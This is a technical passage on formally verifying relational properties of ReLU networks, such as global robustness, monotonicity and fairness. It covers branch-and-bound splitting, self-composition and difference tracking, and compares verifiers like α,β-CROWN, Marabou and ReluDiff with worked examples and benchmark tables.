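In the previous section, a linear program with the input-difference constraint bounded the output difference of g by 1.05, although the true maximum was 0.1. Unstable neurons caused the excess. Branch and bound handles them by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each case separately. A bound that holds in every case holds for the whole problem. With enough cases, the plain composition gives an exact bound, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

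### Two ways to split

A verifier can split the input region or the state of a neuron. To split the region, it cuts the range of one input coordinate, usually in half, and analyzes the two smaller boxes. Narrower inputs give narrower neuron ranges, so some neurons become stable and the relaxation gaps of the others shrink. If a neuron's input range has width w, its gap is at most w/4.

The choice of coordinate matters. Paulsen and colleagues illustrate this with

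f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(5x₁) + ReLU(2x₂) − ReLU(x₂),

where x₁ lies in [1, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Interval propagation bounds the output by [4, 17]. Cutting x₁ at 2 gives [4, 12] for one half and [9, 17] for the other, which together cover the same range as before. Cutting x₂ at 0 makes every neuron stable in both halves. Linear formulas then give [5, 16], which is exact.

To split on a neuron, the verifier considers the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately, where z is the neuron's input. The neuron outputs z in the first case and 0 in the second, so neither case needs a relaxation. But the condition on z usually cuts the input box at an angle, so the remaining region is no longer a box. A linear program can include the condition as one more inequality, but linear bound propagation needs another way to use it.

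Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, describe how α,β-CROWN does this with multipliers. Suppose the verifier wants an upper bound on a linear function p, but only for points of the box where another linear function q is at most 0. For any β ≥ 0, those points satisfy

p ≤ p − βq,

because −βq is not negative there. The largest value of p − βq over the whole box is therefore a sound upper bound, and the verifier can adjust β to make it as small as possible.

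### Splitting g by sign

Both neurons of g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) change state at x = 0, so each copy has two cases, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, and the composed network has four. In all four, g(x) = x and g(x′) = x′, so the output difference is x − x′. With the constraint |x − x′| ≤ 0.1, the largest difference is 0 when x ≤ 0 ≤ x′ and 0.1 in the other three cases, so splitting makes the bound exactly 0.1.

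Without the constraint, the bound is 1 when x and x′ have the same sign. The mixed case x ≥ 0 ≥ x′ still includes x = 1 and x′ = −1, so its bound is 2.

Multipliers can bring the constraint into this mixed case as well. Let p = x − x′ and q = x − x′ − 0.1. Then

p − βq = (1 − β)(x − x′) + 0.1β.

With β = 0 the largest value over the box is 2, and with β = 1 it is 0.1.

Splitting and the constraint remove different errors. Once the verifier fixes the sign of every unstable neuron, it analyzes each copy exactly. But as an earlier section showed, analyzing the copies separately can't give a bound below max f − min f, even when each analysis is exact. Only the constraint can lower the bound further. The table shows both effects for the three small networks on [−1, 1] with ε = 0.1.

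| Network | Constraint, no splitting | Full splitting, no constraint | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) | 0.55 | 1 | 0.1 |
| g(x) | 1.05 | 2 | 0.1 |
| s(x) = ReLU(20x) − ReLU(20x − 2) | 20 | 2 | 2 |

For the step network s, splitting alone gives the exact answer, because the constraint doesn't exclude the worst pair of inputs.

Through the constraint, a split in one copy can also tighten the neuron ranges in the other. Suppose the verifier splits g only at x = 0 and leaves the second copy relaxed. A linear program then gives a bound of 0.6. But if x ≥ 0, the constraint implies x′ ≥ −0.1, so x′ lies in [−0.1, 1] instead of [−1, 1]. The case x ≤ 0 is similar. Recomputing the second copy's neuron ranges with these limits lowers the bound to 0.19 without splitting that copy. A tool that computes neuron ranges only once would not get this improvement.

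### Why enough splitting gives the exact answer

If the verifier fixes the signs of all unstable neurons in both copies, the composed network is linear in each case, and a linear program finds the largest output difference in that case exactly. There are finitely many cases, and the largest result over all of them is the true maximum Δ(ε). Splitting by sign is therefore complete for composed networks whose input and output conditions are linear.

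Splitting by sign also removes the obstacle to monotonicity proofs described in the previous section. Take a single ReLU with inputs x ≤ x′ and consider the difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(x′). If both inputs are positive, the difference is x − x′, which is at most 0. If both are negative, it is 0. If only x′ is positive, it is −x′, which is below 0. The remaining case, where only x is positive, can't occur because x ≤ x′. The upper bound is therefore 0 in every possible case, and the proof succeeds.

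Splitting the input region gives a weaker guarantee. The bounds approach the true maximum as the boxes shrink, but they may never reach it. Finitely many cuts are enough if δ is larger than Δ(ε), but the process may continue forever if the two are equal. Paulsen and colleagues make a similar point about merging two networks that receive the same input. They write that a complete method would eventually prove any positive limit on the difference between the networks, but that it has to reach regions where every neuron is linear to keep the link between the inputs and the output.

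### The cost of splitting the inputs

Suppose a verifier cuts the range [−1, 1] of each copy of g into ten cells of width 0.2. This gives 100 pairs of cells, but the verifier can discard every pair that contains no two inputs within 0.1 of each other. It has to keep 28 pairs: the 10 that use the same cell twice and the 18 ordered pairs of neighbouring cells. Discarding the rest lets interval propagation use the constraint, even though it otherwise ignores ε.

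The resulting bound is still loose. Two neighbouring cells such as [0, 0.2] and [0.2, 0.4] contain inputs up to 0.4 apart, so interval propagation gives a bound of 0.4, four times the true value. Smaller cells improve it slowly:

| Cell width | Pairs to check, one input | Pairs to check, five inputs | Interval bound for g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28 | 17.2 million | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 94 | 7.3 billion | 0.3 |
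| 0.05 | 268 | 1.4 trillion | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 4,468 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.12 |

The counts include pairs of cells that contain just one permitted pair of endpoints. With five inputs, the verifier must choose a pair of cells for each coordinate, so the number of cases is the count for one input raised to the fifth power. For cells of width 0.2, that is 28⁵ = 17,210,368 cases.

The encoding with x and a shift d as inputs needs fewer cases, because the verifier has to split only the range of x. For a cell of width w, interval propagation bounds the difference for g by w + ε. Ten cells of width 0.2 therefore give a bound of 0.3, which is tighter than the bound from the 28 pairs. A bound of 0.12 takes 100 cells for one input, or 10 billion for five. That is far below 1.8 × 10¹⁸, but the count still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

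Linear bounds can need far fewer cuts. In g, both neurons change state only at 0, where the first cut happens to fall. Cutting there in each copy makes every neuron stable, and the constraint then gives exactly 0.1. With several inputs, a neuron usually changes state along a slanted surface that no cut parallel to the axes can follow. For example, if a square is divided into N × N cells, a neuron that changes state on the line x₁ = x₂ stays unstable in the N cells along the diagonal, however small they are. With five inputs, the number of such cells grows roughly as N⁴. Their gaps shrink with the cell width, so the bound keeps improving.

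Modern hardware makes some of these numbers manageable. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a verifier that repeatedly splits a box and can process tens of thousands of the smaller boxes at once on a graphics processor. In batches of 20,000, the 17.2 million pairs would take about 860 rounds, while the 1.4 trillion pairs in the third row would take about 70 million.

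### The cost of splitting by sign

Only unstable neurons need splitting. If each copy has m of them, one copy has up to 2^m sign patterns and the two copies together have up to 2^(2m), which is about a million for m = 10 and a trillion for m = 20.

Many sign patterns are impossible. The four unstable neurons in the composed version of g would have 16 sign patterns if their signs were independent, but only the four cases above matter, because the inputs to ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) can't both be positive. In a network with one input and one hidden layer of m neurons, the neurons change state at no more than m points, which divide the input range into at most m + 1 pieces. Two copies then have at most (m + 1)² combinations of pieces, or 121 for m = 10. With more inputs and layers, the number of possible patterns can grow much faster.

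The input-difference constraint excludes more patterns. If the inputs of two corresponding neurons never differ by more than 0.1, one can be positive while the other is negative only if both are within 0.1 of zero. The two neurons will therefore have the same sign for most pairs of inputs. But the verifier still has to find which patterns are impossible, and it may have to solve a linear program to rule out each one.

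Fukuda and colleagues counted unstable neurons in two copies of a network, with 2,068 ReLUs in total. An average of 17.2 ReLUs were unstable when one eighth of the input coordinates could change, and 406.2 when all of them could. Seventeen unstable ReLUs allow about 131,000 sign patterns, while 406 allow more than 10¹²². The study's image benchmarks used small boxes around individual images, so a region that covers all possible images could leave many more neurons unstable.

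In practice, α,β-CROWN splits on only a few neurons and relaxes the rest. The second copy makes each split less effective, because the verifier must combine every case in one copy with every case in the other. Suresh and colleagues calculate that if a verifier has time for M subproblems and divides its splits evenly among n copies, each copy gets M^(1/n) cases. With 10,000 subproblems and two copies, each copy gets 100 cases. Splitting each copy separately would allow 5,000 cases for each, but the verifier would no longer bound every combination of cases jointly.

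### Tests on merged networks in 2020

Paulsen and colleagues tested how well splitting worked on merged networks with the tools of the time. They merged each of 49 networks with a copy whose weights had been shortened from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Both networks received the same input, and the test was whether their outputs could differ by more than a fixed limit. ReluVal, which splits input ranges, and DeepPoly, which doesn't split, analyzed the merged networks. Their own method, ReluDiff, also splits inputs but bounds the differences between corresponding neurons directly. Each tool had 30 minutes per problem.

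The DeepPoly failure on two identical networks mentioned earlier came from a preliminary test. More time would not have helped, since DeepPoly computes a single bound and stops. ReluVal ran for several hours without finding a proof, while ReluDiff found one in less than a second.

The main experiments covered 842 problems, of which ReluDiff proved 745, ReluVal 413 and DeepPoly 322:

| Networks and inputs | Problems | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
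|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), 5 inputs | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| Digits, all 784 pixels vary slightly, 300 neurons | 100 | 100 | 47 | 34 |
| Digits, all pixels vary slightly, 1,024 neurons | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits, all pixels vary slightly, 4,096 neurons | 100 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits, 3 pixels vary fully, 300 neurons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Digits, 3 pixels vary fully, 1,024 neurons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
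| Digits, 3 pixels vary fully, 4,096 neurons | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Human activity from phone sensors, 561 inputs | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

ReluVal did well on the merged networks when only three pixels could vary, even though each could take any value from black to white. Splitting three coordinates takes relatively little computation. DeepPoly also proved most of these problems without splitting, so many of them may have been easy. When all 784 pixels could vary, halving every pixel's range once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. With each pixel allowed to vary by three grey levels in either direction, ReluVal proved fewer than half of the problems for the smallest network and none for the larger two.

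The collision-avoidance networks have few inputs, but splitting took a lot of computation there too. On one property, which Paulsen and colleagues checked for 42 networks, ReluVal had to verify more than 66 million sub-intervals, while ReluDiff had to verify about 66 thousand. ReluVal proved the property for 34 of the networks in just over six hours, and ReluDiff proved it for all 42 in less than a minute. Both tools split inputs, so the thousandfold difference in sub-intervals comes mostly from how tight their bounds were before each split.

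These experiments compare two networks on one input, so only the test on identical networks applies directly to self-composition, as the case ε = 0. The same limit on the output difference would be harder to prove for a positive ε, but a realistic limit δ would also be larger, and ReluVal might have been able to prove it.

The counts in the table don't transfer in the same way. In the merged networks, each split of an input narrows its range in both halves at once. With two separate inputs, a verifier has twice as many coordinates to split and has to account for the difference between them, which suggests the plain composition would do worse. But ReluVal replaces unstable neurons with constant limits, so its results probably understate what splitting can achieve with better linear bounds. Paulsen and colleagues write that bisecting inputs suits control networks with few input signals, and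 leave open whether it works well elsewhere.

### Current verifiers

Branch and bound has improved much since 2020. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), α,β-CROWN can split both the input region and the states of neurons. Since 2025, it can also discard parts of a region that can't contain a violation and tighten the neuron ranges in what remains. In a composed network, tightening such as the narrowing of x′ from [−1, 1] to [−0.1, 1] in the example above would help.

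The 2026 contest added two benchmarks that seem to involve relational properties or comparisons of networks, monotonic_acasxu_2026 and isomorphic_acasxu_2026. Each has 50 problems with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Both come only in VNN-LIB 2.0, which, unlike version 1.0, can describe several applications of a network. Ladner and colleagues had not received descriptions of the benchmarks when they published the results, so the benchmark names are the main clue to what the problems test. "Monotonic" presumably refers to two runs of one network and "isomorphic" to two networks that should behave alike.

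α,β-CROWN achieved the best score, or tied for it, on both benchmarks. This follows from its total of 600 points on the contest's extended track, which had six benchmarks worth at most 100 points each. CORA, a verifier based on zonotopes, entered only these two of the six and scored 158 out of 200. The contest measures each tool against the best one on that benchmark, so these scores don't show how many of the problems any tool solved. A tool could get 100 points for solving five problems if no other tool solved more.

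The scores also don't show how well plain composition worked, because the tools may link the copies in different ways. PyRAT came third on this track, and its developers say it can handle the new properties because it uses zonotopes that track relations between inputs and networks.

NN4Sys, an older benchmark in the contest, includes monotonicity checks, which compare two inputs, for networks used in databases and video streaming. Its problems are also available in VNN-LIB 1.0, so the network files for these checks presumably already contain both copies of the network. But NN4Sys also includes ordinary checks on prediction error, and the overall scores don't separate the two kinds of check.

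None of these 2025 and 2026 results measures what a current branch-and-bound verifier can do with the plain composition alone. The closest are two baselines from Fukuda and colleagues, which split individual neurons in two copies of the network but also use bounds on the differences between corresponding neurons. Fukuda and colleagues know of only one earlier branch-and-bound method for relational properties, RABBit, and it also links the copies when it computes bounds.

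## When does plain self-composition give useful results?

Plain self-composition has worked on small networks. Every successful proof in the studies below is for a network with at most 60 hidden neurons per copy. On networks of that size, it can check properties of all pairs of similar inputs, using solvers built for single runs.

With a complete solver, each self-composition query ends in a proof or a real counterexample. Checking a new property requires changing only the input and output conditions. Boetius and Leue express five global properties in this way: monotonicity, Lipschitz continuity, a form of fairness and two versions of global robustness. The second version of robustness gives the classifier an extra class that means "not robust here". Two close inputs must then get the same label unless at least one of them gets the extra class, so the network can still have boundaries between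 its ordinary labels.

Boetius and Leue ran no experiments, so they report no network sizes, run times or success rates. They recommend α,β-CROWN for future tests because it already accepts arbitrary computation graphs, including copies joined to auxiliary networks. They see the approach as useful for comparing general verifiers with specialised ones and for checking properties that have no specialised verifier.

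Tool support has improved since then. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) reports that the teams behind several leading solvers have committed to the new query format. Ladner and colleagues report that tools handled most of the benchmarks in this format and fell back to version 1.0 for unknown constructs. For a relational property, this fallback works only if the network file already contains both copies.

### Fairness in four small networks

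Khedr and Shoukry used self-composition to check individual fairness. Their solver, PeregriNN, replaces each ReLU with its triangle relaxation and refines the approximation until it finds a proof or a counterexample. They trained networks on four public datasets about income (Adult), credit risk (German Credit), reoffending (COMPAS) and law students (Law School). Each network had two hidden layers of 20 neurons, or 30 for German Credit. They don't report the number of inputs or the run times.

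They divided the input space by its categorical features, with one part for each combination of categories, and ran the solver on each part separately. All their percentages for German Credit are multiples of 1/81, so that dataset probably had 81 parts. The table gives the share of parts they certified as fair when similar people may differ only in the sensitive attribute.

| Dataset | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, fairness training | Change in test accuracy |
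|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.77% | 97.86% | 84.55% to 82.33% |
| German Credit | 14.81% | 92.59% | 75.30% to 72.66% |
| COMPAS | 47.22% | 100% | 68.30% to 65.08% |
| Law School | 34.16% | 70.10% | 87.60% to 84.90% |

These percentages describe the networks, not the solver's success rate. PeregriNN is complete, so the uncertified parts presumably contain counterexamples. But Khedr and Shoukry don't mention a time limit or timeouts, so the share of queries the solver decided is unknown.

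The fairness training also uses the composed network. It adds a penalty equal to a linear upper bound on |f(x) − f(x′)| over all pairs of inputs, similar or not. The penalty therefore discourages any variation in the score, and a network with zero penalty would be fair only because it was constant. Khedr and Shoukry track the share of positive decisions to detect whether the network is becoming constant. On Adult, the share fell only from 20.8% to 18.1%. On Law School, when they also allowed small differences in numerical features, it fell from 21.5% to 9.1%, and accuracy dropped by almost eight percentage points.

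Composition also found unfairness that checks around the training data had missed. On Adult, with a tolerance of 0.03 for each feature, the local check certified 100%, but the global check certified 66% of the parts. This global figure is hard to reconcile with the 6.6% certified at a tolerance of 0.02. A larger tolerance adds pairs to check, so it can't raise the certified share for a fixed network and a complete solver. The two figures may come from different networks, or some runs may have stopped early.

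### Restricting the property to confident predictions

Athavale and colleagues used Marabou to check robustness and fairness for confident predictions. Confidence is the probability that softmax assigns to the winning class. With a threshold κ, the solver looks for a pair that satisfies three conditions:

|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every i, conf(f(x)) > κ, and class(f(x)) ≠ class(f(x′)).

For fairness, the sensitive attributes must differ and only the other features have to be close.

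With two classes, the confidence condition sets a minimum change in the output. Let s(x) be the first class's score minus the second's. The confidence exceeds κ exactly when |s(x)| is greater than

t = ln(κ/(1 − κ)).

The label changes only if s reaches zero or changes sign, so a violation requires s to change by more than t between two close inputs. The threshold t therefore plays the role of δ. It rises from 0 at κ = 0.5 to about 1.1 at κ = 0.75 and about 4.6 at κ = 0.99, so a higher κ leaves more room for loose bounds.

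For example, let s be the network g on [−1, 1], with ε = 0.1. If g(x′) is at most 0, then g(x) is at most 0.1, a confidence of 0.525, so the property holds for every threshold from 0.525 upwards. A linear program with separate triangles can prove this only from a threshold of 0.67, because at x = 0.433 and x′ = 0.333 it allows the first copy to output 0.717 while the second outputs 0. Above 0.73 the property holds trivially, because g never reaches that confidence.

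To approximate softmax in a form that Marabou accepts, Athavale and colleagues first rewrite the probability of class i, with scores z₁, …, zₙ, as a sigmoid:

σ(zᵢ − ln Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(zⱼ)).

They then replace the logarithm with the largest competing score plus ln(n − 1). This is never smaller than the logarithm, so the result never overstates the probability. Their printed formula has the wrong sign in front of ln(n − 1). Finally, they replace the sigmoid with 35 line segments, which are off by at most 0.005. Marabou has no "if" construct, so they use minimum and maximum operations to select the right segment.

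With three classes, the error is largest when one competing score is far below the other. If the scores are 0.35, 0 and −100, the true probability of the first class is 0.59, but the approximation gives 0.41. To keep proofs sound, Athavale and colleagues lower the threshold by the largest possible error before they search.

They trained one network on each of the four datasets that Khedr and Shoukry used, with up to 50 neurons per network. In a later paper, Athavale and colleagues put the largest at 15 ReLUs, perhaps because the earlier figure includes other neurons. The fairness results were:

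| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Threshold κ | Marabou's answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, gender | 0.5 | proof | 10 seconds |
| German Credit, age | 0.5 | proof | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.5 | counterexample | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.5 | counterexample | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.99 | counterexample | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.999 | proof | 171 minutes |

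Marabou answered all six queries, and every answer is conclusive except the one at 0.99. When Athavale and colleagues ran the COMPAS network on the counterexample for ethnicity, its true confidence was 0.969. They conclude that the network is fair above 0.999 and unfair below 0.969, but they leave the range between, which includes 0.99, undecided.

The two German Credit proofs probably compare applicants who are identical apart from gender or age. At a threshold of 0.5, the confidence condition excludes almost nothing in a two-class network, so if other features could also differ slightly, pairs near the boundary between the labels would violate the property. The robustness tests found such a boundary in this network.

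For those tests, Athavale and colleagues varied ε from 0.001 to 1.0 and the threshold κ from 0.5 to 0.9. Marabou found counterexamples for κ below 0.7 and proved robustness for κ above 0.75. A binary search over κ took 45 seconds and gave 0.75 as the lowest threshold at which the network is robust. The other three networks were robust for every threshold above 0.5, and the proofs took 50 seconds or less. The plots show only proofs and counterexamples, so Marabou apparently decided every robustness query.

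A proof can also be quick because there was little to prove. Athavale and colleagues warn that a network with low confidence everywhere satisfies the property vacuously. A network that gives nearly all inputs the same label would also be easy to verify, and the accuracies they report, between 0.71 and 0.94, don't rule out that their networks do this.

### The same method on larger networks

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues retested their 2024 method as a baseline for a new verifier, with two hours and 32 GB of memory per query. They also added a symmetric form of the property, which counts a pair as a violation only if the network is confident about both inputs. If the threshold is 80% and a small change to a photo moves the network's output from "dog" at 95% to "cat" at 60%, the pair violates the original property but not the symmetric one. With two classes, a symmetric violation requires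 the score difference to change by more than 2t.

The table combines the results of the older method for both forms of the property.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs per copy | Classes | Results of the older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 4 | 7 | 2 | 4 proofs, each in about 2 seconds |
| Particle classification at CERN (LHC) | 16 | 80 | 5 | 8 false alarms, 2 timeouts |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | 5 | 2 false alarms, 4 timeouts |
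| Human activity from phone sensors (HAR) | 561 | 500 | 6 | out of memory on all 20 |

The older method decided 4 of the 40 queries, all on the smallest network. Some of the failures have causes other than the second copy of the network. Athavale and colleagues attribute the false alarms on the particle network to the softmax approximation, which has a large error with five classes. Marabou returned these false alarms within about three seconds.

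The timeouts are better evidence about the composition itself. On the particle network at κ = 0.99, Marabou ran for two hours without returning any answer, not even a false alarm. Two copies with 80 ReLUs each were already too large for it to verify in that time, even though the property holds at this threshold. The new verifier proved both forms of it within six seconds. A faster solver might do better than Marabou, but these results don't include one.

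### From "infeasible" in 2017 to "feasible"

Boetius and Leue write that verifying global robustness "was found to be infeasible" in 2017 but is feasible today. Their 2017 source is a paper by Katz and colleagues, who write more mildly that the state of the art "seems insufficient" for global robustness. The solver from that paper could already handle a few dozen nodes. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the solver, also reports proofs of global robustness only on small networks.

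Larger networks were difficult to verify even with one copy. Katz and colleagues ran 15 local robustness tests on a collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, and each test took between 5 seconds and 10.6 hours on one machine. They recommended focusing for the time being on a property that limits how far the scores can move from those of a fixed reference input and can be checked without a second copy.

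Boetius and Leue cite two specialised methods as evidence that global verification has become feasible. One is the twin-network encoding of Wang, Huang and Zhu, which constrains differences at the hidden layers. The other checks fairness by dividing the input space and analysing the network forwards and backwards. Both go beyond plain self-composition, and Boetius and Leue say that their own formalism doesn't remove the need for specialised techniques.

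Boetius and Leue, citing work by Hanin and Rolnick, suggest that verification may have become feasible because trained networks use far fewer patterns of active and inactive ReLUs than they could in theory. Branch and bound can then finish quickly, provided the solver can rule out the missing patterns in large groups. If this explanation is right, plain self-composition should benefit too, because fewer patterns in each copy mean fewer combinations across the copies.

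The sizes of the verified networks show little sign of this benefit so far. The networks in the 2022 and 2024 studies had at most a few dozen neurons per copy, about as many as Katz and colleagues could handle in 2017. The newer studies mainly extended the method to other properties.

### Which conditions help

Athavale and colleagues varied the confidence threshold and ε on fixed networks, but no study separately varied network size, the number of inputs or the number of unstable neurons. Most of the following conclusions are therefore inferences from comparing different networks.

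Results vary most clearly with network size. The successful proofs involve at most 60 ReLUs per copy, and the failures in the 2026 test begin at 80. Having few inputs doesn't guarantee success, since the collision-avoidance network has only five and still caused timeouts. Marabou splits on ReLU states, so the number of ReLUs may matter more than the number of inputs. The activity network has many of both, so its failures don't show which matters more.

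Having few unstable neurons should help too, although none of these studies counts them. Khedr and Shoukry's division by category fixes inputs, which probably makes some neurons stable. Katz and colleagues had already proposed splitting the domain into parts in which ReLUs keep a single state and checking those parts in parallel.

Another option is to use networks without ReLUs. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) studies global robustness and fairness for networks made of logic gates. A SAT solver, which decides whether a logical formula can be true, can represent these gates exactly, so this approach avoids the imprecision of the triangle relaxation.

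A tolerant threshold makes a property easier to prove, but the proof can still take a long time. For ethnicity on COMPAS, the proof at a threshold of 0.999 took about 400 times as long as finding a counterexample at 0.99, because a search can stop at the first violating pair while a proof has to cover every case. Proofs are probably slowest when the threshold is just above the lowest one for which the property holds.

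Self-composition adds much less to the search space when the two inputs differ in only one attribute. If two applicants have ten features each and differ only in gender, the copies share the other nine features, so the composed network has eleven input variables instead of twenty. This may be why the German Credit proofs took only about ten seconds. The solver still has to analyse the ReLUs in both copies, because the change in gender can affect all of them.

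## What does bounding the difference at every layer add?

A verifier that relaxes the two copies separately loses the relation between them at the first unstable neuron, even if it is given a bound on the input difference. Difference tracking preserves this relation by bounding the difference between corresponding neurons at every layer. For the example network g with ε = 0.1, it lowers the bound on the output difference from 1.05 to 0.2, and the bound now shrinks to 0 as ε does.

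### Rules for affine layers and ReLUs

Let a and a′ be the vectors that enter a layer in the two copies, and let Δ_in = a − a′. An affine layer computes weighted sums and adds offsets. Both copies use the same weights and offsets, so

Δ_out = (Wa + b) − (Wa′ + b) = W Δ_in.

The offsets cancel, so if coordinate j of Δ_in lies between −rⱼ and rⱼ, the absolute value of coordinate i of Δ_out is at most Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ| rⱼ.

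For a ReLU neuron, let Δz be the difference between its inputs in the two copies and Δh the difference between its outputs. Δh equals Δz if both inputs are positive and 0 if both are negative, and it always lies between 0 and Δz. When the verifier knows the sign of Δz, these bounds are linear: 0 ≤ Δh ≤ Δz if Δz is never negative, and Δz ≤ Δh ≤ 0 if it is never positive.

If Δz ranges over [p, q] with p < 0 < q, the possible pairs (Δz, Δh) form two triangles that meet at the origin. Wang and colleagues enclose both triangles between two lines:

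p(q − Δz)/(q − p) ≤ Δh ≤ q(Δz − p)/(q − p).

At Δz = 0 the true Δh is 0, but the lines allow values up to −pq/(q − p) in either direction. This is the formula for a single neuron's relaxation gap, with the range of the difference in place of the neuron's input range. If Δz lies in [−0.1, 0.1], the error at Δz = 0 is at most 0.05, whether the neuron's input ranges over [−1, 1] or [−100, 100].

### The three example networks again

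In g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the input differences of the two neurons are x − x′ and −(x − x′). With ε = 0.1, both lie in [−0.1, 0.1], and so do the output differences after the ReLUs. The last layer subtracts one from the other, which gives

[−0.1, 0.1] − [−0.1, 0.1] = [−0.2, 0.2].

The true range is [−0.1, 0.1]. The remaining factor of 2 arises because the verifier treats the two neurons' differences as unrelated. If x − x′ = 0.1, the outputs of ReLU(x) differ by the full 0.1 only when both inputs are at least 0, and the outputs of ReLU(−x) differ by −0.1 only when both inputs are at most 0. No such pair of inputs meets both conditions, but the verifier combines the two extremes to get its bound of 0.2.

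The table compares bounds for the three small networks on [−1, 1] with ε = 0.1. The method in the third column represents each difference as an interval. The method in the fourth uses the two lines above and keeps the bounds as formulas in x − x′.

| Network | Input constraint only | Differences as intervals | Differences as formulas | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
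| g(x) | 1.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| s(x) = ReLU(20x) − ReLU(20x − 2) | 20 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Formulas give the exact answer for the networks in the top and bottom rows. In each of these, both neurons have the same input difference and the output layer subtracts one neuron from the other, so the terms in x − x′ cancel. In g the input differences have opposite signs, so the terms add up instead.

If ε is 0 instead of 0.1, every difference at every layer is 0, whatever the weights are. Difference tracking therefore proves that two identical copies agree on the same input, which DeepPoly failed to do on a merged network. For positive ε, the interval version of the bound is ε times a constant that depends only on the weights, which is 2 for g.

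The constant can be large in a deep network. If the absolute weights entering each neuron add up to 3, every affine layer triples the bound, and six such layers multiply ε by 729. For ε = 1/255, the bound on the output difference is then about 2.9. A single copy's output range [L, U] may give a smaller bound, U − L, so a verifier should compute both and keep the smaller.

Difference tracking also makes some monotonicity proofs very short. Suppose g has two inputs x ≤ x′. Then ReLU(x) − ReLU(x′) is at most 0 and ReLU(−x) − ReLU(−x′) is at least 0. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives g(x) − g(x′), which is therefore at most 0, so g never decreases. A linear program with only the input constraint couldn't prove monotonicity even for a single ReLU.

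For ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), the signs of the neurons' differences are not enough, because both differences are at most 0 and subtracting one from the other could give a positive number. But ReLU(x + 1) is stable on [−1, 1], so its difference is exactly x − x′. The difference for ReLU(x) is at least x − x′, so the output difference is again at most 0. This proof needs the range of a neuron in each copy as well as the difference between the copies.

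### Linking the copies at every neuron

Wang and colleagues use the name "basic twin-network encoding" for the plain composition, which links the two copies only at their inputs and outputs. Their 2022 interleaving encoding adds two variables for each pair of corresponding hidden neurons, one for the difference before the ReLU and one for the difference after it.

For the small network from an earlier section, ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂) − ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂)), a linear program that linked the two copies only at the inputs bounded the output difference by ±1.34 for ε = 0.1. With difference tracking, both hidden neurons have input differences within ±0.15, and the ReLUs don't enlarge them. Subtracting one hidden output from the other gives a difference within ±0.3, which the last ReLU doesn't enlarge either.

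The linear bounds improve this to the published ±0.275. That figure comes from using ±0.3 as the range of the last ReLU's input difference, although the formulas for the hidden layer already limit it to ±0.25. Using this smaller range gives ±0.25 for the output difference, whose exact range is ±0.2.

Wang and colleagues also compared their method with exact solvers on the basic encoding, using networks that predict cars' fuel consumption:

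| Hidden neurons | Integer programming, basic encoding | Reluplex, basic encoding | Interleaving encoding | Exact bound | Interleaving bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.0583 | 0.0657 |
| 16 | 0.8 seconds | 8 hours | 1 second | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| 32 | 74 seconds | over 24 hours | 5 seconds | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| 64 | over 24 hours | over 24 hours | 50 seconds | unknown | 0.0731 |

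For the largest network in the table, a search around the data points found an output change of 0.0452, so the true maximum lies between 0.0452 and 0.0731. The method left half of the neurons in these networks unrelaxed, so the tight bounds are not due to difference tracking alone. On a digit classifier with 5,824 hidden neurons, where the method relaxed all but 30 neurons per layer, it took 3.5 hours. The bound for one output was 1.521, about three times the largest change the search found.

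A bound that is somewhat loose can still be useful. Wang and colleagues trained a network to estimate the distance to the car ahead from a small camera image, and proved that the estimate changes by at most 0.0568 when each pixel changes by up to 2/255. Adding the network's largest error on the data set, 0.0730, gives 0.1298, and their analysis of the controller showed that the car stays safe for errors up to 0.14. But the 0.0730 was measured, not proven, so the safety argument still depends on how well the data represent real driving.

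### DiffPoly and joint tuning

RaVeN, the 2024 verifier of Banerjee and colleagues, computes the difference bounds with a method called DiffPoly, which combines the difference rules with the range of each neuron in each copy. If a neuron is always active in both copies, Δh is exactly Δz, and if it is always inactive in both, Δh is 0. If it is always active in one copy and always inactive in the other, Δh is also linear.

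When a neuron is unstable, DiffPoly can bound the difference by applying the difference rule or by subtracting the separate bounds, and it keeps the tighter result. For one neuron in RaVeN's worked example, the difference rule gives an upper bound of 6, while subtracting the separate bounds gives 20.625. RaVeN then adds all the valid bounds to its final optimization problem, including those that DiffPoly discarded.

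DiffPoly uses the slope of a smooth activation to bound the difference in its outputs. If the slope lies between m and M over the relevant range, then Δh lies between mΔz and MΔz. A sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so a sigmoid neuron shrinks any difference to at most a quarter of its size. For identical inputs the bound is 0, which POPQORN could not prove in the earlier test on identical recurrent networks.

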